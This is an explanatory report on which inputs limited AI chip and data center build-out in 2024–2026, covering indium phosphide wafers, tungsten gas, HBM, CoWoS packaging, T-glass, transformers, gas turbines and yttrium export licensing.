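AXT finished doubling its indium phosphide capacity in August, months ahead of schedule, and plans to double it again in 2027. It raised about $632 million from investors in April to pay for the expansion. Coherent has prepaid $25.4 million for future wafers, and Lumentum has prepaid $43.5 million. The money funds more production in Beijing, and exports from there will still need permits.

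Coherent is also expanding in the United States and Europe. Its Texas lines turn InP wafers into lasers and light detectors. Reuters describes the project there as a doubling of InP wafer capacity, but it increases demand for wafers from AXT and its competitors rather than adding a source outside China. Anderson told investors that Coherent had secured the wafers it needed for the expansion.

Sumitomo and JX are the main alternative suppliers. LandMark signed a long-term contract with Sumitomo in April 2026, but an industry source told Reuters that Sumitomo uses much of its output itself. Some American laser makers are trying to produce their own wafers. Analysts expect a new wafer plant to take two to three years to start production, so plants that companies began planning after the February 2025 listing might not add to supply until 2027 or 2028.

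Chinese producers are growing faster. Yunnan Germanium, Xinyao's parent company, is spending about $28 million to raise its capacity to 450,000 wafers a year. In June, a source at a large Chinese producer told Reuters that his company was focusing on the domestic market and that Coherent and Lumentum were unlikely to change suppliers easily. Five months later, Coherent signed a letter of intent to buy at least $601 million of six-inch wafers from China's Guangdong Xianrui between 2027 and 2029, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Optics Technology Pens USD601 Million InP Substrates Supply Deal*. The same week, Yunnan Germanium agreed to supply another American company, Applied Optoelectronics, for five years.

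At $5,000 each, $601 million would buy about 40,000 six-inch wafers a year. A six-inch wafer has roughly nine times the area of a two-inch one, so this equals about 360,000 two-inch wafers, nearly half of Zhou's figure for world capacity in 2026. The companies still have to agree on specifications, prices and export licences, so the wafers may not arrive on schedule. Even so, the deal suggests that China's export controls have not led Coherent to avoid Chinese suppliers. The company needs more wafers than its existing suppliers can make, and much of the new capacity is in China.

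### Slow shipments to Taiwan

In August 2026, the Japanese newspaper *Nikkei* reported that Taiwanese companies were having trouble getting germanium, quartz materials and permanent magnets from China. Tom's Hardware, which summarized the report, wrote that longer customs procedures had caused some companies to lose orders. China has required licences for germanium since 2023 and for some quartz products since late 2024.

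The delays seem to have been selective. The companies that complained make optical technology, semiconductor equipment and aerospace products, although many other industries also use these materials. Tom's Hardware concluded that China was probably slowing particular supply chains in Taiwan while letting less sensitive trade continue. Licensing makes this possible because the ministry knows the buyer and the end use before it decides.

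The evidence comes from affected companies and does not include shipment volumes, so it can't show how much trade the delays stopped. The reports describe lost orders at suppliers, not lost production at TSMC or any other AI chipmaker. Ordinary backlogs could explain some of the delays, but several Taiwanese companies in strategically important industries had the same problem at once, which looks more like policy than chance.

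### Tungsten and chipmaking gas

China announced export controls on some tungsten products together with those on InP. Chipmakers use tungsten hexafluoride gas to deposit tungsten in tiny holes, where it connects the transistors to the wiring above them. The gas is made from tungsten powder, and China dominates world tungsten production.

*Do China's export curbs on tungsten threaten Japan's AI chip supply chain?* (Ma, 2026) reported in June that the price of the gas had tripled in a year to more than 1,700 yuan (about $251) per kilogram. Japan's tungsten imports from China in April were half the 2025 monthly average. Two Japanese gas makers, Showa Denko Kanto and Central Glass, reportedly planned to suspend production in July because their stocks were running low. They had warned customers including Samsung.

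Tungsten powder accounts for about 60% of the cost of making the gas. If powder alone had caused the increase in the gas's price, and producers had passed on only their extra costs, powder prices would have had to rise by about 330%. Growing demand from chipmakers probably also contributed.

The planned halts at two gas makers would have directly affected the supply of a chipmaking material, but they would not necessarily have halted production at Samsung, because South Korean and Chinese companies also make the gas and chipmakers hold stocks. Ma's article reports that prices had risen, imports had fallen and companies expected a production stop, but it does not report any loss of chips.

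### Why did the wafer controls have more effect?

Controls on InP wafers caused more trouble for AI hardware suppliers than controls on gallium metal, even though China makes a much smaller share of the world's wafers than of its gallium. Reuters puts Sumitomo and AXT's combined share of InP wafers at almost 80% and JX's at around 10%. If Sumitomo and AXT are about the same size, Japan makes roughly half of the world's wafers. The HHI by country would then be between about 4,100 and 5,000, around half of gallium's 9,804.

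The number of producers able to take on a new customer therefore mattered more than the total number of producers. A laser maker has to test a new supplier's wafers for defects and check that lasers made from them last, so changing suppliers takes a long time even when wafers are available. In 2026, few were available. Gallium buyers can change suppliers more easily because a refiner can purify metal from many sources to the same grade.

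Gallium is also easier to divert than InP wafers. A trader can relabel a small package of metal, and the final buyer doesn't need to know which refinery produced it. InP wafers come from a few identifiable manufacturers, in sizes and compositions that particular customers have approved. AXT depends on the ministry for future permits, so it has a strong reason not to help customers evade the rules. The main way around the wafer controls is to process the wafers in China, which is legal but requires the customer to find a Chinese laser maker.

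There is less evidence about stocks. American companies had only about nine weeks' supply of gallium at the end of 2025, and comparable figures for InP wafers are not public. Rapid growth would have made any reserve run out sooner, since six months' supply lasts only three months once a company doubles its production. Stocks probably gave laser makers some time in 2025, but they do not explain why gallium buyers were able to keep operating for longer.

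Demand growth explains more of the alarm over InP among AI companies. AXT also makes gallium arsenide wafers in China, which has required licences to export them since August 2023. These wafers are also finished crystals, and AXT has repeatedly said that late permits held back its sales, yet the controls caused no comparable alarm. Young said that data center lasers need little gallium arsenide because the devices are small, and AXT's revenue from the material was only $9.1 million in the third quarter of 2026. InP buyers wanted more wafers than all the manufacturers together could make, so they had almost no other source when a permit was late.

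The same explanation fits tungsten, although China's tungsten controls apply to raw and partly processed materials. Gas makers had low stocks and few other sources of tungsten powder while their customers were making more chips. A control on a raw material can therefore hurt chip suppliers too, if demand is rising and other sellers have little to spare.

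## Which inputs limited AI chip production in 2024 to 2026

Advanced packaging was the main limit on AI chip production in late 2024 and early 2025. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) became a tighter limit than packaging later in 2025, and in 2026 the most advanced processor wafers also ran short. All three are manufactured products that only a few companies can make. No raw element appears to have limited AI chip output in these years, although several became much more expensive.

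### How much of each component AI chips used

Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, estimated the world supply of three inputs and how much of it the four largest AI chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used. The inputs are high-bandwidth memory (HBM), advanced logic wafers (which carry the processor circuits) and TSMC's CoWoS packaging, which connects processor and memory through a thin layer of silicon wiring called an interposer.

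The team uses different data for each supply estimate. For wafers, it divides TSMC's published wafer revenue for each generation of chips by an estimated price per wafer, then scales the result up to account for TSMC's market share of roughly 90%. For HBM, it uses estimated total sales of $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. TSMC does not disclose its packaging capacity, so the team uses analysts' figures for the end of each year and assumes steady growth in between.

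On the demand side, the team estimates how many chips each designer sold and shifts them back by eight to ten weeks, to when factories used the components. It adds chips that companies made but did not sell, such as the Nvidia H20s that US export controls blocked in April 2025. It then converts chips into components. For packaging, the formula is

CoWoS wafers = chips ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield)

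where the yield is the fraction of packages that work. For Nvidia in 2025, the result was about 377,000 wafers. Analysts put TSMC's capacity at around 37,500 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 70,000 a year later, or about 645,000 over the whole year, so Nvidia used about 58% of it.

The first estimates, from March 2026, showed the four designers using over 90% of CoWoS capacity and over 90% of HBM by value in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced logic dies. Epoch AI later refined the method and revised these shares to about 87%, 90% and 10%. Companies do not report most of the numbers behind these estimates, including yields and sales of each chip, but other analysts get similar results. The market research firm TrendForce estimated Nvidia's share of HBM in 2025 at 68%, compared with 69% in these estimates.

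### From packaging to memory to wafers

The quarterly estimates are less reliable than the annual ones, but the change they show is large.

| Quarter | CoWoS used by the four designers | HBM used by the four designers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Q4 2024 | 98% | 64% |
| Q1 2025 | 99% | 85% |
| Q4 2025 | 84% | 97% |

The packaging shortage eased because TSMC added capacity quickly. Memory became scarcer partly because each chip needed more of it. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), while the H100 had 80. Chinese companies had also bought a lot of HBM before US export controls took effect in December 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that Samsung shipped about 7 million stacks to China that month. The controls then left more of the supply to American designers, who soon used nearly all of it.

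Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% of the four designers' spending on chip components in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, while packaging fell from 19% to 15%. Total spending on components grew from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. Memory's share could have risen because designers put more of it in each chip, so the rise alone is not evidence of a shortage.

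Logic wafers also became a constraint in 2026. In January, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said cloud companies had told him their bottleneck was TSMC's silicon (Stratechery, *TSMC Risk*). In March, SemiAnalysis's *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) described the biggest constraints as memory and wafers from N3, TSMC's 3-nanometer process. Nearly all the main AI chip families were moving to N3 at once. The analysis estimated that AI would take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. These shares are not directly comparable with the 10% for 2025, which also covers older processes and leaves out the ordinary processors and network chips in AI servers.

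Packaging became less scarce but remained in short supply. TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* cites a TrendForce projection that the gap between CoWoS supply and demand would narrow from about 20% in early 2026 to about 10% by the end of the year. *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang, 2026) reports that Wei still called capacity "extremely tight" in July. In September, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported shortages of packaging and of TSMC's two newest types of wafer.

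### Why a high share is not proof of a shortage

Chipmakers got through the helium shutdown by outbidding other buyers, who normally use three-quarters of the supply. AI chip designers could do the same for logic wafers in 2025, because phone and computer makers used most of them. But AI chips already used almost all HBM, so their output could grow only as fast as memory makers added capacity, unless designers put less memory in each chip. A high AI share of an input's use therefore suggests that the input limits AI chip production.

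However, AI companies can use a high share of a specialized product's supply without the product being scarce. If they are the only buyers of a part, they use 100% of what its makers sell, even if half the production lines are idle. The HBM estimate measures supply by sales, so it would not include unused capacity. The CoWoS estimate measures capacity, so its 98% and 99% figures are stronger evidence of scarcity.

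Stockpiling can also raise the share. Under Epoch AI's middle assumptions, Nvidia ended 2025 with about $1 billion of HBM that it had bought in the fourth quarter but not yet put into chips, equal to about 9% of that quarter's HBM sales. The stockpile suggests that Nvidia expected memory to be scarce, but also that a lack of memory was not holding up every chip.

Suppliers also base their capacity plans on what other suppliers can produce. Chiam and colleagues point out that TSMC has no reason to build packaging lines for more processors than its wafer plants can make. Packaging lines could therefore run close to full capacity even when wafer supply was what limited production.

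A share below 100% doesn't prove there was spare supply, because the part the four designers did not use includes purchases by Meta, Microsoft, Huawei and others, as well as idle capacity and errors in the estimates. Determining whether an input was short requires other evidence, such as prices, delivery times and unfilled orders.

### Prices, delivery times and unfilled orders

The evidence is strongest for memory. CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem* noted that SK Hynix had reportedly sold its entire 2026 output and stopped taking new orders for major memory products. In October 2026, the company announced that its HBM and ordinary memory were effectively sold out through 2029 and that customers wanted more than twice what it could supply (권 and 박, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청*). It had signed long-term agreements with 14 customers. Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage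 to last through 2030* (2026) reports that these cover more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity.

As with indium phosphide, some of this demand may be inflated. But the long-term agreements include deposits, and some customers are changing their designs. *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026) reports that, according to SK Hynix's managers, customers were switching from 12-layer memory stacks to 8-layer ones so they could build more AI chips from a limited supply. The same number of memory dies makes one and a half times as many 8-layer stacks. Customers would have little reason to switch if they could buy all the memory they wanted.

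Memory makers could shift production from phone and computer memory to HBM, but the gain would be limited. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 25% fall in consumer device sales would free ordinary memory equal to nearly 80% of HBM demand in 2026. HBM takes about three times as much wafer area for the same amount of memory, so those wafers would meet only about a quarter of that demand. Memory makers also had less reason to switch because ordinary memory had become so profitable.

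According to the analysis, TSMC would run its N3 logic lines above their rated capacity in the second half of 2026. TSMC needs more cleanroom space before it can install more machines, so supply was expected to stay below demand for two years. Using a quarter of the N3 wafers meant for smartphones in 2026 for AI instead would allow about 700,000 more Nvidia Rubin processors, but only if there was enough memory and packaging for them. Memory and wafers therefore both seem to have limited output in 2026, with the scarcer of the two varying by chip and customer.

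Packaging seems to have been a less severe constraint. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* put delivery times for packaging equipment at eight months, which is short compared with the time it takes to build a chip factory. This helps explain why packaging shortages eased first.

### T-glass

The Japanese company Nitto Boseki (Nittobo) makes roughly 90% of the world's T-glass, the low-expansion cloth in the substrates under AI chips. That share alone gives the market an HHI of at least 8,100, which is Akimitsu's score for CoWoS.

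Nittobo makes the cloth by melting silica-rich material in electric furnaces at 1,600 to 1,700 degrees Celsius, spinning the glass into yarn and weaving it into an ultrathin fabric, according to Tom's Hardware's *Shortages of crucial chip packaging material threatens AI accelerator supply chains*. Other companies combine the cloth with resin and copper foil to make laminates, which form the core of the substrate. The cloth keeps the resin from expanding too much.

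T-glass lengthens by 2.8 parts per million for each degree Celsius, according to TrendForce's *Nittobo Reportedly Plans 2028 Next-Gen T-Glass* (2026). This is close to the figure for silicon and about half that of E-glass, the ordinary cloth under cheaper chips. Any difference in expansion adds up along the package, so a bigger package bends more. Nvidia's processors probably grew from 814 square millimeters in the Hopper generation to 1,700 in Blackwell. Tom's Hardware reports these as interposer sizes, but 814 is the area of Hopper's processor die. If both processors were square, Blackwell's would be about 45% longer on each side, and the mismatch across it would grow by the same proportion.

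Demand has grown faster than Nittobo can add furnaces. T-glass prices have risen by 20 to 30%, and delivery times for laminates have increased from 8–10 weeks to more than 20. An analyst at the brokerage Yuanta said that suppliers had stopped quoting delivery times. Bilal Hachemi, who follows substrates at the research firm Yole Group, said he had never seen Nvidia go directly to a supplier so far up the chain to secure material.

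The modest price rise understates the shortage because Nittobo has chosen not to charge as much as it could. TrendForce's *Nittobo Raises FY2027 Net Profit Forecast by JPY 3B* (2026) reported in August that the company planned no further increases and wanted stable prices while it expanded. Its customers could pay more. Nittobo expects its whole electronic materials business, which also sells other kinds of glass cloth and yarn, to earn ¥77.8 billion (about $490 million) this fiscal year, roughly 1% of what the four AI chip designers spent on components in 2025.

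Hachemi did not expect fiberglass cloth supply to catch up with demand before the second half of 2027, when new capacity at Nittobo's Fukushima plant should be running. *High-end fiberglass cloth supply tightens; shortages to persist through 2027* (Wang, June 2026) gave a slightly later date for supply to catch up. Nittobo is also doubling yarn production in Taiwan and paying a competitor, Nan Ya Plastics, to weave some of its cloth.

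In August, Nittobo planned to triple its T-glass capacity between the fiscal years ending in March 2026 and March 2029, but its president, Hisanobu Hayashi, said that "even this expansion will not be enough". In November, the company added ¥20 billion (about $127 million) of investment and raised the target to 3.6 times the fiscal 2025 level by fiscal 2029 (Li, 2026, *Nittobo's T-Glass supply crunch deepens despite 3.6-fold capacity expansion plan*).

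Even late 2027 may be too early to expect relief. Tripling in three years means growth of about 44% a year, while TSMC's CoWoS capacity will reportedly nearly triple in two years or less, from around 70,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to at least 200,000 in 2027 (Chen, 2026, *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*). The substrate under each Rubin chip is also larger and has more layers than its predecessor's, according to TrendForce's *Glass Fiber Cloth* (2026).

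Rival makers could close the gap, but they have struggled to make good enough cloth. Taiwan Glass, Grace Fabric and several Chinese companies have produced similar materials, but with low yields. DIGITIMES's *AI驅動高階玻纖布需求 帶動台日業者擴產與第二梯隊供應商布局* (2026) reports that a second group of suppliers is forming around Taiwan Glass, Nan Ya and Fulltech. It says their new capacity will add usable supply only after they raise their yields and customers test the cloth. Another Japanese company, Unitika, makes thin low-expansion cloth, but for smartphone chips.

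Substrate makers could also replace the core of resin and cloth with a solid sheet of glass. Larger AI packages are bringing glass substrates closer to commercial use, according to Yu (2026), in *JNTC-TOPPAN glass substrate push signals AI packaging supply-chain shift*, but glass is not yet a ready substitute. Nittobo plans to release a version of T-glass that expands about 30% less, as early as 2028.

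There is little evidence so far that the T-glass shortage has reduced AI chip output. Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Amazon had booked most of Nittobo's premium cloth for 2026, and Apple reportedly sent executives to Japan to negotiate for supply. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said it had secured all the parts it needed. Smaller AI chip designers and makers of phones and other consumer devices are probably the buyers most at risk.

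### Ajinomoto's insulating film

The layers of wiring on either side of the substrate's core need thin insulation between them. Ajinomoto, a Japanese company, has over 95% of the market for this insulation, which it makes as a resin film. Larger packages need more film area and often more layers, so demand for film grows faster than the number of chips. *The ABF substrate data center roadmap* (Uko, 2026) describes supply shortages and technical problems as packages get larger, but there is no clear report of an AI chip delayed for lack of film.

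Chinese buyers may already have less access. *Ajinomoto reportedly cuts ABF chip packaging film supply to China by 30%* (James, August 2026) reported that Ajinomoto had told customers in mainland China to expect smaller deliveries. China makes less than 5% of the film it needs. The reported cut followed new Chinese restrictions on rare earth exports, so it could be retaliation, but Ajinomoto might also be short of film and favoring its biggest customers elsewhere.

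### Has any raw element run short?

The inputs that have run short are all engineered materials or finished components.

| Input | Tightest period | Evidence of shortage | What slows expansion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CoWoS packaging | Late 2024 to early 2025 | AI chips took 98–99% of capacity | Equipment deliveries of seven to nine months |
| HBM | Since mid-2025 | Customers want over twice what SK Hynix can supply | New factories and difficult processes |
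| N3 logic wafers | 2026 | Production lines above rated capacity | Cleanroom space |
| T-glass | 2026, probably to late 2027 or beyond | Laminate deliveries of over 20 weeks | Furnaces, yields and customer tests |

Indium phosphide wafers also fit this pattern, and the latest evidence from Broadcom, which designs AI chips with Google, does too. On December 4, 2026, EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* reported that Broadcom had named optical components and circuit boards as limits, along with wafers and packaging.

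Packaging recovered fastest because TSMC already knew the process and mostly needed more machines. A new maker of T-glass or HBM can get the raw ingredients, but it has to learn the process, raise its yield and pass customers' tests, which can take years.

Tungsten came closest among raw elements to causing a loss of chips, but even planned halts at two Japanese gas makers led to no reported loss. Helium and gallium prices rose far more than T-glass prices, yet AI chip production continued. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang included copper when he listed what the company had secured.

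The absence of reported shortages of raw materials is weaker evidence than the data on memory and packaging. Epoch AI tracks only three components and no raw materials. Chipmakers rarely discuss their stocks of particular elements, and outsiders could mistake a shortage of a metal for a shortage of the part made from it. But only a small or brief shortage could have gone unnoticed, because a large and long one would have left TSMC or the memory makers with idle factories at a time when they were selling everything they could make.

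## Transformers, turbines and the materials the grid needs

A data center also needs electricity, and in 2026 the equipment that supplies it was hard to get. The largest transformers took up to four years to arrive, and one of the three major gas turbine makers was already selling production slots for 2031. Most of the waiting was due to full factories, slow permits and crowded grids, and materials have played a smaller part so far. The rare earth yttrium, which helps protect turbine blades from heat, cost more than 100 times as much in North America as in China in November 2026, but there is no clear case of a turbine arriving late because of it.

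### From the power plant to the server

Generators in large power plants usually produce electricity at 10,000 to 25,000 volts. A generator step-up transformer raises this to hundreds of thousands of volts to reduce losses on the transmission line. At the other end of the line, a power transformer in a substation lowers the voltage, and smaller distribution transformers lower it again for use in buildings. Switchgear, which consists of circuit breakers and switches in metal cabinets, disconnects any section that develops a fault.

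The best averages for American waiting times come from Wood Mackenzie's surveys in the second quarter of 2025. Power Magazine reports the averages for transformers, and Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025) reports those for switchgear. ESS News' *US transformer market faces severe supply constraints* (2026) has a more recent estimate from analysts at the consultancy PwC. The figures for cables come from the IEA's *Rising component prices and supply chain pressures*, and those for turbines come from a July report to investors by GE Vernova (2026), an American maker of turbines and grid equipment.

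| Equipment | Wait for delivery | Prices and demand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power transformers | 128 weeks on average in mid-2025; up to four years for the largest in 2026 | Prices up 77% since 2019 |
| Generator step-up transformers | 144 weeks on average in mid-2025 | US demand up 274% since 2019 |
| Switchgear | 44 weeks on average in mid-2025 | About $5 billion of unfilled orders for one type at GE Vernova |
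| Transmission cables | Two to three years; over five for direct current | Prices nearly double those of 2019 after inflation |
| Large gas turbines | GE Vernova expects to be mostly sold out through 2030 by the end of 2026 | Orders in early 2026 over 20% dearer than in late 2025 |

PwC's figure of four years is a maximum and Wood Mackenzie's 128 weeks is an average, so comparing them does not show whether waits have grown since 2025.

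Switchgear is the easiest of these to expand. GE Vernova shipped about 9,000 units of its main type in 2025 and planned to increase that to about 10,500 in 2026, mostly by adding shifts and automating existing factories. Extra shifts would not have raised output if copper or steel had been the limit.

### Is steel the limit on transformers?

The magnetic field in a transformer's core reverses 120 times a second on the American grid, even when the data center draws little power. Each reversal loses a little energy, and over decades these losses add up to a large electricity bill. A transformer of the same power made with ordinary steel instead of grain-oriented electrical steel would be bigger, run hotter and waste more energy.

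The aligned grains are hard to produce. A mill rolls steel containing about 3% silicon into sheets roughly a quarter of a millimeter thick, then heats them for days at up to about 1,200 degrees Celsius. Tiny particles in the steel stop most grains from growing, while the few that point the right way grow until they fill the sheet. If the chemistry or the heating is slightly wrong, other grains grow too and the steel loses much of its value.

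Companies in China, Japan, South Korea, Russia and several European countries make this steel. The United States has one producer, Cleveland-Cliffs, and *Power transformer lead times hit record* (2026), from the investment blog Awesome Capital, says that the company faces capacity limits. The American market would have an HHI of 10,000 if only domestic producers were counted, but that overstates the risk because a transformer maker can import the steel or a finished core, and a utility can import the whole transformer. Tariffs make all three more expensive. Makers of small distribution transformers can also use amorphous metal, an alloy without crystal grains, but it needs a larger core and is rarely used in the largest transformers.

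PwC's analysts attribute the four-year waits to raw material shortages as well as surging demand, but the growth in supply suggests that steel was not a hard limit. Wood Mackenzie's *Transformer troubles* estimates that American demand for power transformers has risen 116% since 2019 and that supply falls 30% short of it. Supply is therefore about 1.5 times 2019 demand (2.16 × 0.7). If the market was roughly in balance in 2019, buyers now get about 50% more transformers than they did then, and manufacturers in the US or abroad have obtained enough steel to make them.

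Prices also suggest that factories are scarcer than materials. Wood Mackenzie's *4 years into a difficult transformers market in the US* says that steel and copper costs once drove transformer prices, but that manufacturers' margins on power transformers have since quadrupled. Assuming the margin was originally 10% of the price, its rise would account for about 30 points of the 77% price increase if Wood Mackenzie measured margins in dollars, or about 61 points if it measured them as a share of the price. Materials, labor and other costs would account for the rest.

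High margins at transformer makers do not rule out a steel shortage. If a mill rations its steel at a stable price, as Nittobo has done with T-glass, the makers that get some can still charge more for their transformers.

Factory capacity is hard to add because large transformers are mostly made to order. Workers wind the copper coils largely by hand, dry the insulation in an oven and test each unit at high voltage, and a new winder needs long training. Manufacturers are expanding in the United States, Mexico and South Korea. Imports help too. GE Vernova booked $800 million of American transformer orders in the first half of 2026, which its factories around the world will fill. But new winding lines will all need core steel, so steel could become the tighter limit later.

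### Gas turbines

Many developers want their own gas plants because the local grid cannot supply power soon enough. *The Hidden Supply Chain Risk in AI* (Bazilian, Matisek and Amoah, 2026) calls the resulting rush for gas turbines the biggest consequence of the AI buildout.

GE Vernova had contracts for 116 gigawatts of gas turbines at the end of June, almost six years of output at its production rate at the time of 20 gigawatts a year. In October, it said it expected to have at least 130 gigawatts under contract by the end of the year. Its competitors also have backlogs. Jaffe (2026), writing for the energy training company EUCI, put Siemens Energy's at 69 gigawatts and Mitsubishi's at 35 gigawatts for large turbines alone.

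Some of this demand could disappear. Of GE Vernova's 116 gigawatts, 63 were reservations for production slots, which are less firm than orders. The company shipped only 3 gigawatts in the second quarter, well below the 5 needed for a rate of 20 a year, although shipments vary a lot from quarter to quarter.

Data centers account for only about 20% of the contracted gigawatts, which leaves them room to outbid other buyers, as chipmakers did for helium. But slots through 2030 are almost all taken, so a late buyer would have to persuade another buyer to give one up.

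Turbine makers are expanding, but cautiously. GE Vernova installed more than 200 new machines in its gas turbine factories in 2025 and planned another 200 for 2026. It expects to produce 24 gigawatts a year in 2028 and 30 in 2030. Customers' down payments are funding the expansion, which protects the company if orders collapse, as they did after a similar American boom in the early 2000s. Siemens Energy has raised its forecast for gas turbines added worldwide from 90–100 gigawatts a year to 110–120, according to S&P Global's *Siemens Energy lifts global gas turbine outlook on data center demand* (2026).

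The blades are the hardest part to make. In the most efficient turbines, the burning gas is hotter than the melting point of the metal it strikes. Manufacturers cast the first rows of blades from nickel alloys with cobalt, chromium, aluminum and small amounts of rarer metals such as tantalum and rhenium. They often grow each blade as a single crystal, because hot metal under load tends to stretch and crack where crystals meet. Cool air flows through channels inside the blade, and a thin ceramic coating keeps out some of the heat.

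That coating is mostly zirconium oxide, which conducts heat poorly. Pure zirconium oxide changes its crystal structure as it heats and cools, and the resulting change in volume would crack the coating. Adding about 7 or 8% yttrium oxide by weight prevents this. TechSpot's *The world is running out of yttrium* notes that some of the alloys also contain yttrium.

### Yttrium under Chinese licensing

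China began requiring export licences for yttrium in April 2025. Over the next eight months it exported 17 tons of yttrium products to the United States, down from 333 tons in the previous eight, according to the Taipei Times (2026). Shipments have been irregular since then. 王 (2026) reported on the Chinese news site Guancha that about 60 tons of yttrium oxide went to the United States in March 2026, none in May or June, and some again in July. Some Chinese suppliers with licences were reluctant to ship because they feared that the material would end up with a banned user.

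Japan's imports of yttrium oxide from China fell even more, from 887 tons in the first nine months of 2025 to 18 tons in the same period of 2026. Japan bought more from South Korea, the United States and others, but its total imports still fell by about 70%, to 294 tons.

The price gap for yttrium is far larger than the one for gallium. On November 17, yttrium oxide cost about $1,650 per kilogram in North America, about $1,150 in Europe and about $9 in China, according to *Can price floors fund rare earth projects beyond China?* (2026). Few people trade yttrium outside China, so the prices there may reflect a small number of urgent purchases.

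Even at such prices, yttrium adds little to the cost of a turbine. If coating one large turbine takes 100 kilograms of yttrium oxide, which is probably an overestimate, the oxide would cost $165,000, while the turbine sells for tens of millions of dollars. At 400 megawatts per turbine, Siemens Energy's forecast of up to 120 gigawatts a year implies up to 300 turbines and 30 tons of yttrium oxide, plus whatever is needed to repair existing turbines. USGS estimates that mines produced ore containing 10,000 to 15,000 tons of yttrium oxide in 2025. Turbine makers would therefore need only a small part of the normal supply, if they could buy it before other users.

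They do seem to have been near the front. 王 reports that two North American coating companies had paused some production by February 2026 because they lacked yttrium. One saved what it had left for large customers such as engine makers and turned away small and foreign ones. An aerospace consultant told the Taipei Times that the shortage had not hurt engine production. In November, the Japanese engine parts maker IHI also said its production was unaffected so far.

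The turbine makers' statements are consistent with this, but most are old. In late 2025, Mitsubishi Heavy said that its turbine business had no problems, according to a Reuters article on the shortage by Jackson, Lampert and colleagues. That December, GE Vernova had enough yttrium to last into 2026 and was working with the American government to build up stocks, according to *GE Vernova working with US government to boost stocks of yttrium* (2025). It was also developing substitutes for some rare earths, though some of the substitutes cost more or performed worse. In the second quarter of 2026 it shipped 29 gas turbines, 38% more than a year earlier, so it probably had no serious yttrium shortage, at least until that summer.

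In May 2026, Reuters reported that a big American company with military and civilian businesses was losing hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue a month because it could not get Chinese rare earth licences. The White House raised the loss with China. But the report covered rare earths in general and did not link the company's products or losses to power turbines.

Chip factories need yttrium too. Etching machines cut patterns into wafers with plasma, which also wears away the inside of the machine. A coating containing yttrium reduces the number of particles that break off and land on the wafer. An industry source told Jackson and colleagues that the shortage was a "9 out of 10" in severity. Richard Thurston, head of Great Lakes Semiconductor, expected slower production and higher costs but thought immediate shutdowns unlikely. In August 2026, the Japanese coating supplier Mitsui Kinzoku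 said it had no yttrium to spare for exports to China, but the memory maker Kioxia reported no effect on its production.

New supply will be slow to arrive because there is little capacity outside China to separate yttrium from the other rare earths in the ore. The consultancy CRU estimates that China has about 99% of the world's capacity to separate heavy rare earths, the group that includes yttrium. USA Rare Earth delivered its first yttrium oxide from a demonstration plant in Colorado in November 2026. The Australian company Lynas plans to produce it in Malaysia by 2028, and the French company Solvay expects its first raw material from Brazil that year. Until then, coating companies depend on stocks of unknown size and on the exports China licenses.

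### Ways around the grid

A developer who cannot wait for a grid connection can generate power on site, but most ways of doing so have their own material constraints.

Aeroderivative turbines, which are adapted from jet engines, are the quickest to install. GE Vernova took orders for 61 of them in the second quarter of 2026, and for 52 heavy-duty turbines. Aeroderivatives need the same kinds of alloys and coatings as heavy-duty turbines, and airlines compete for some of the same parts. Gas-fired piston engines avoid this problem because they are mostly iron, steel and aluminum and have no coated turbine blades. Each one produces far less power than a turbine, so a large data center needs dozens.

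Fuel cells generate electricity from gas through a chemical reaction instead of burning it. The solid oxide type, which several data center companies have ordered, has a ceramic layer of zirconium oxide that usually contains yttrium or scandium. China put both metals under export licensing in April 2025. A buyer who chooses fuel cells to avoid the turbine queue may still depend on Chinese export licenses.

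Batteries can help a data center run on a small grid connection. They charge when the grid has spare capacity and supply the data center at peak times, so a utility may agree to connect it before finishing upgrades. Metal Radar's *Theme of the Day* lists lithium, cobalt and nickel among the materials for such batteries. Most new grid batteries use lithium iron phosphate, which contains no cobalt or nickel, but they need graphite, most of which China processes.

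On-site generation also removes only some of the transformers. If the plant is next to the data center, the power can travel at medium voltage, so the developer can do without the largest units. Newer solid-state transformers use fast electronic switches and a much smaller core, usually without grain-oriented steel. GE Vernova planned to deliver its first prototype to a cloud company by the end of 2026. A one-gigawatt data center would need 200 solid-state transformers of 5 megawatts each.

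Building data centers in another country can shorten the wait for a grid connection if that country's grid has spare capacity. It does much less to shorten the wait for equipment, since the same few companies supply turbines and large transformers worldwide. If enough developers move to the same country, a queue for grid connections will form there too.

### How many data centers have been delayed?

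The IEA's *World Energy Outlook*, published in November 2026, found that grid connection delays and shortages of power equipment, chip packaging and memory were limiting data center growth. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what local grids can now support, and the agency expects some will never open, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*.

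A grid connection can take years even if every transformer is in stock. The grid operator first has to check whether its lines and substations can carry the new load. If they can't, someone has to pay for an upgrade, get permits and build it. The IEA says permits are still the main cause of delays to transmission lines, especially in rich countries, although it now calls equipment supply a critical limitation too. Skilled workers are also scarce. Latitude Media reports that electricians, line workers, pipefitters and welders were in short supply before AI construction added to the demand.

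The amount of delayed capacity is hard to establish. Developers often request connections at several sites when they plan to build at only one, so counting canceled or stalled requests overstates the loss. The IEA's earlier estimate that grid constraints could put about a fifth of planned capacity at risk of delay by 2030 is a forecast, not a count of late projects.

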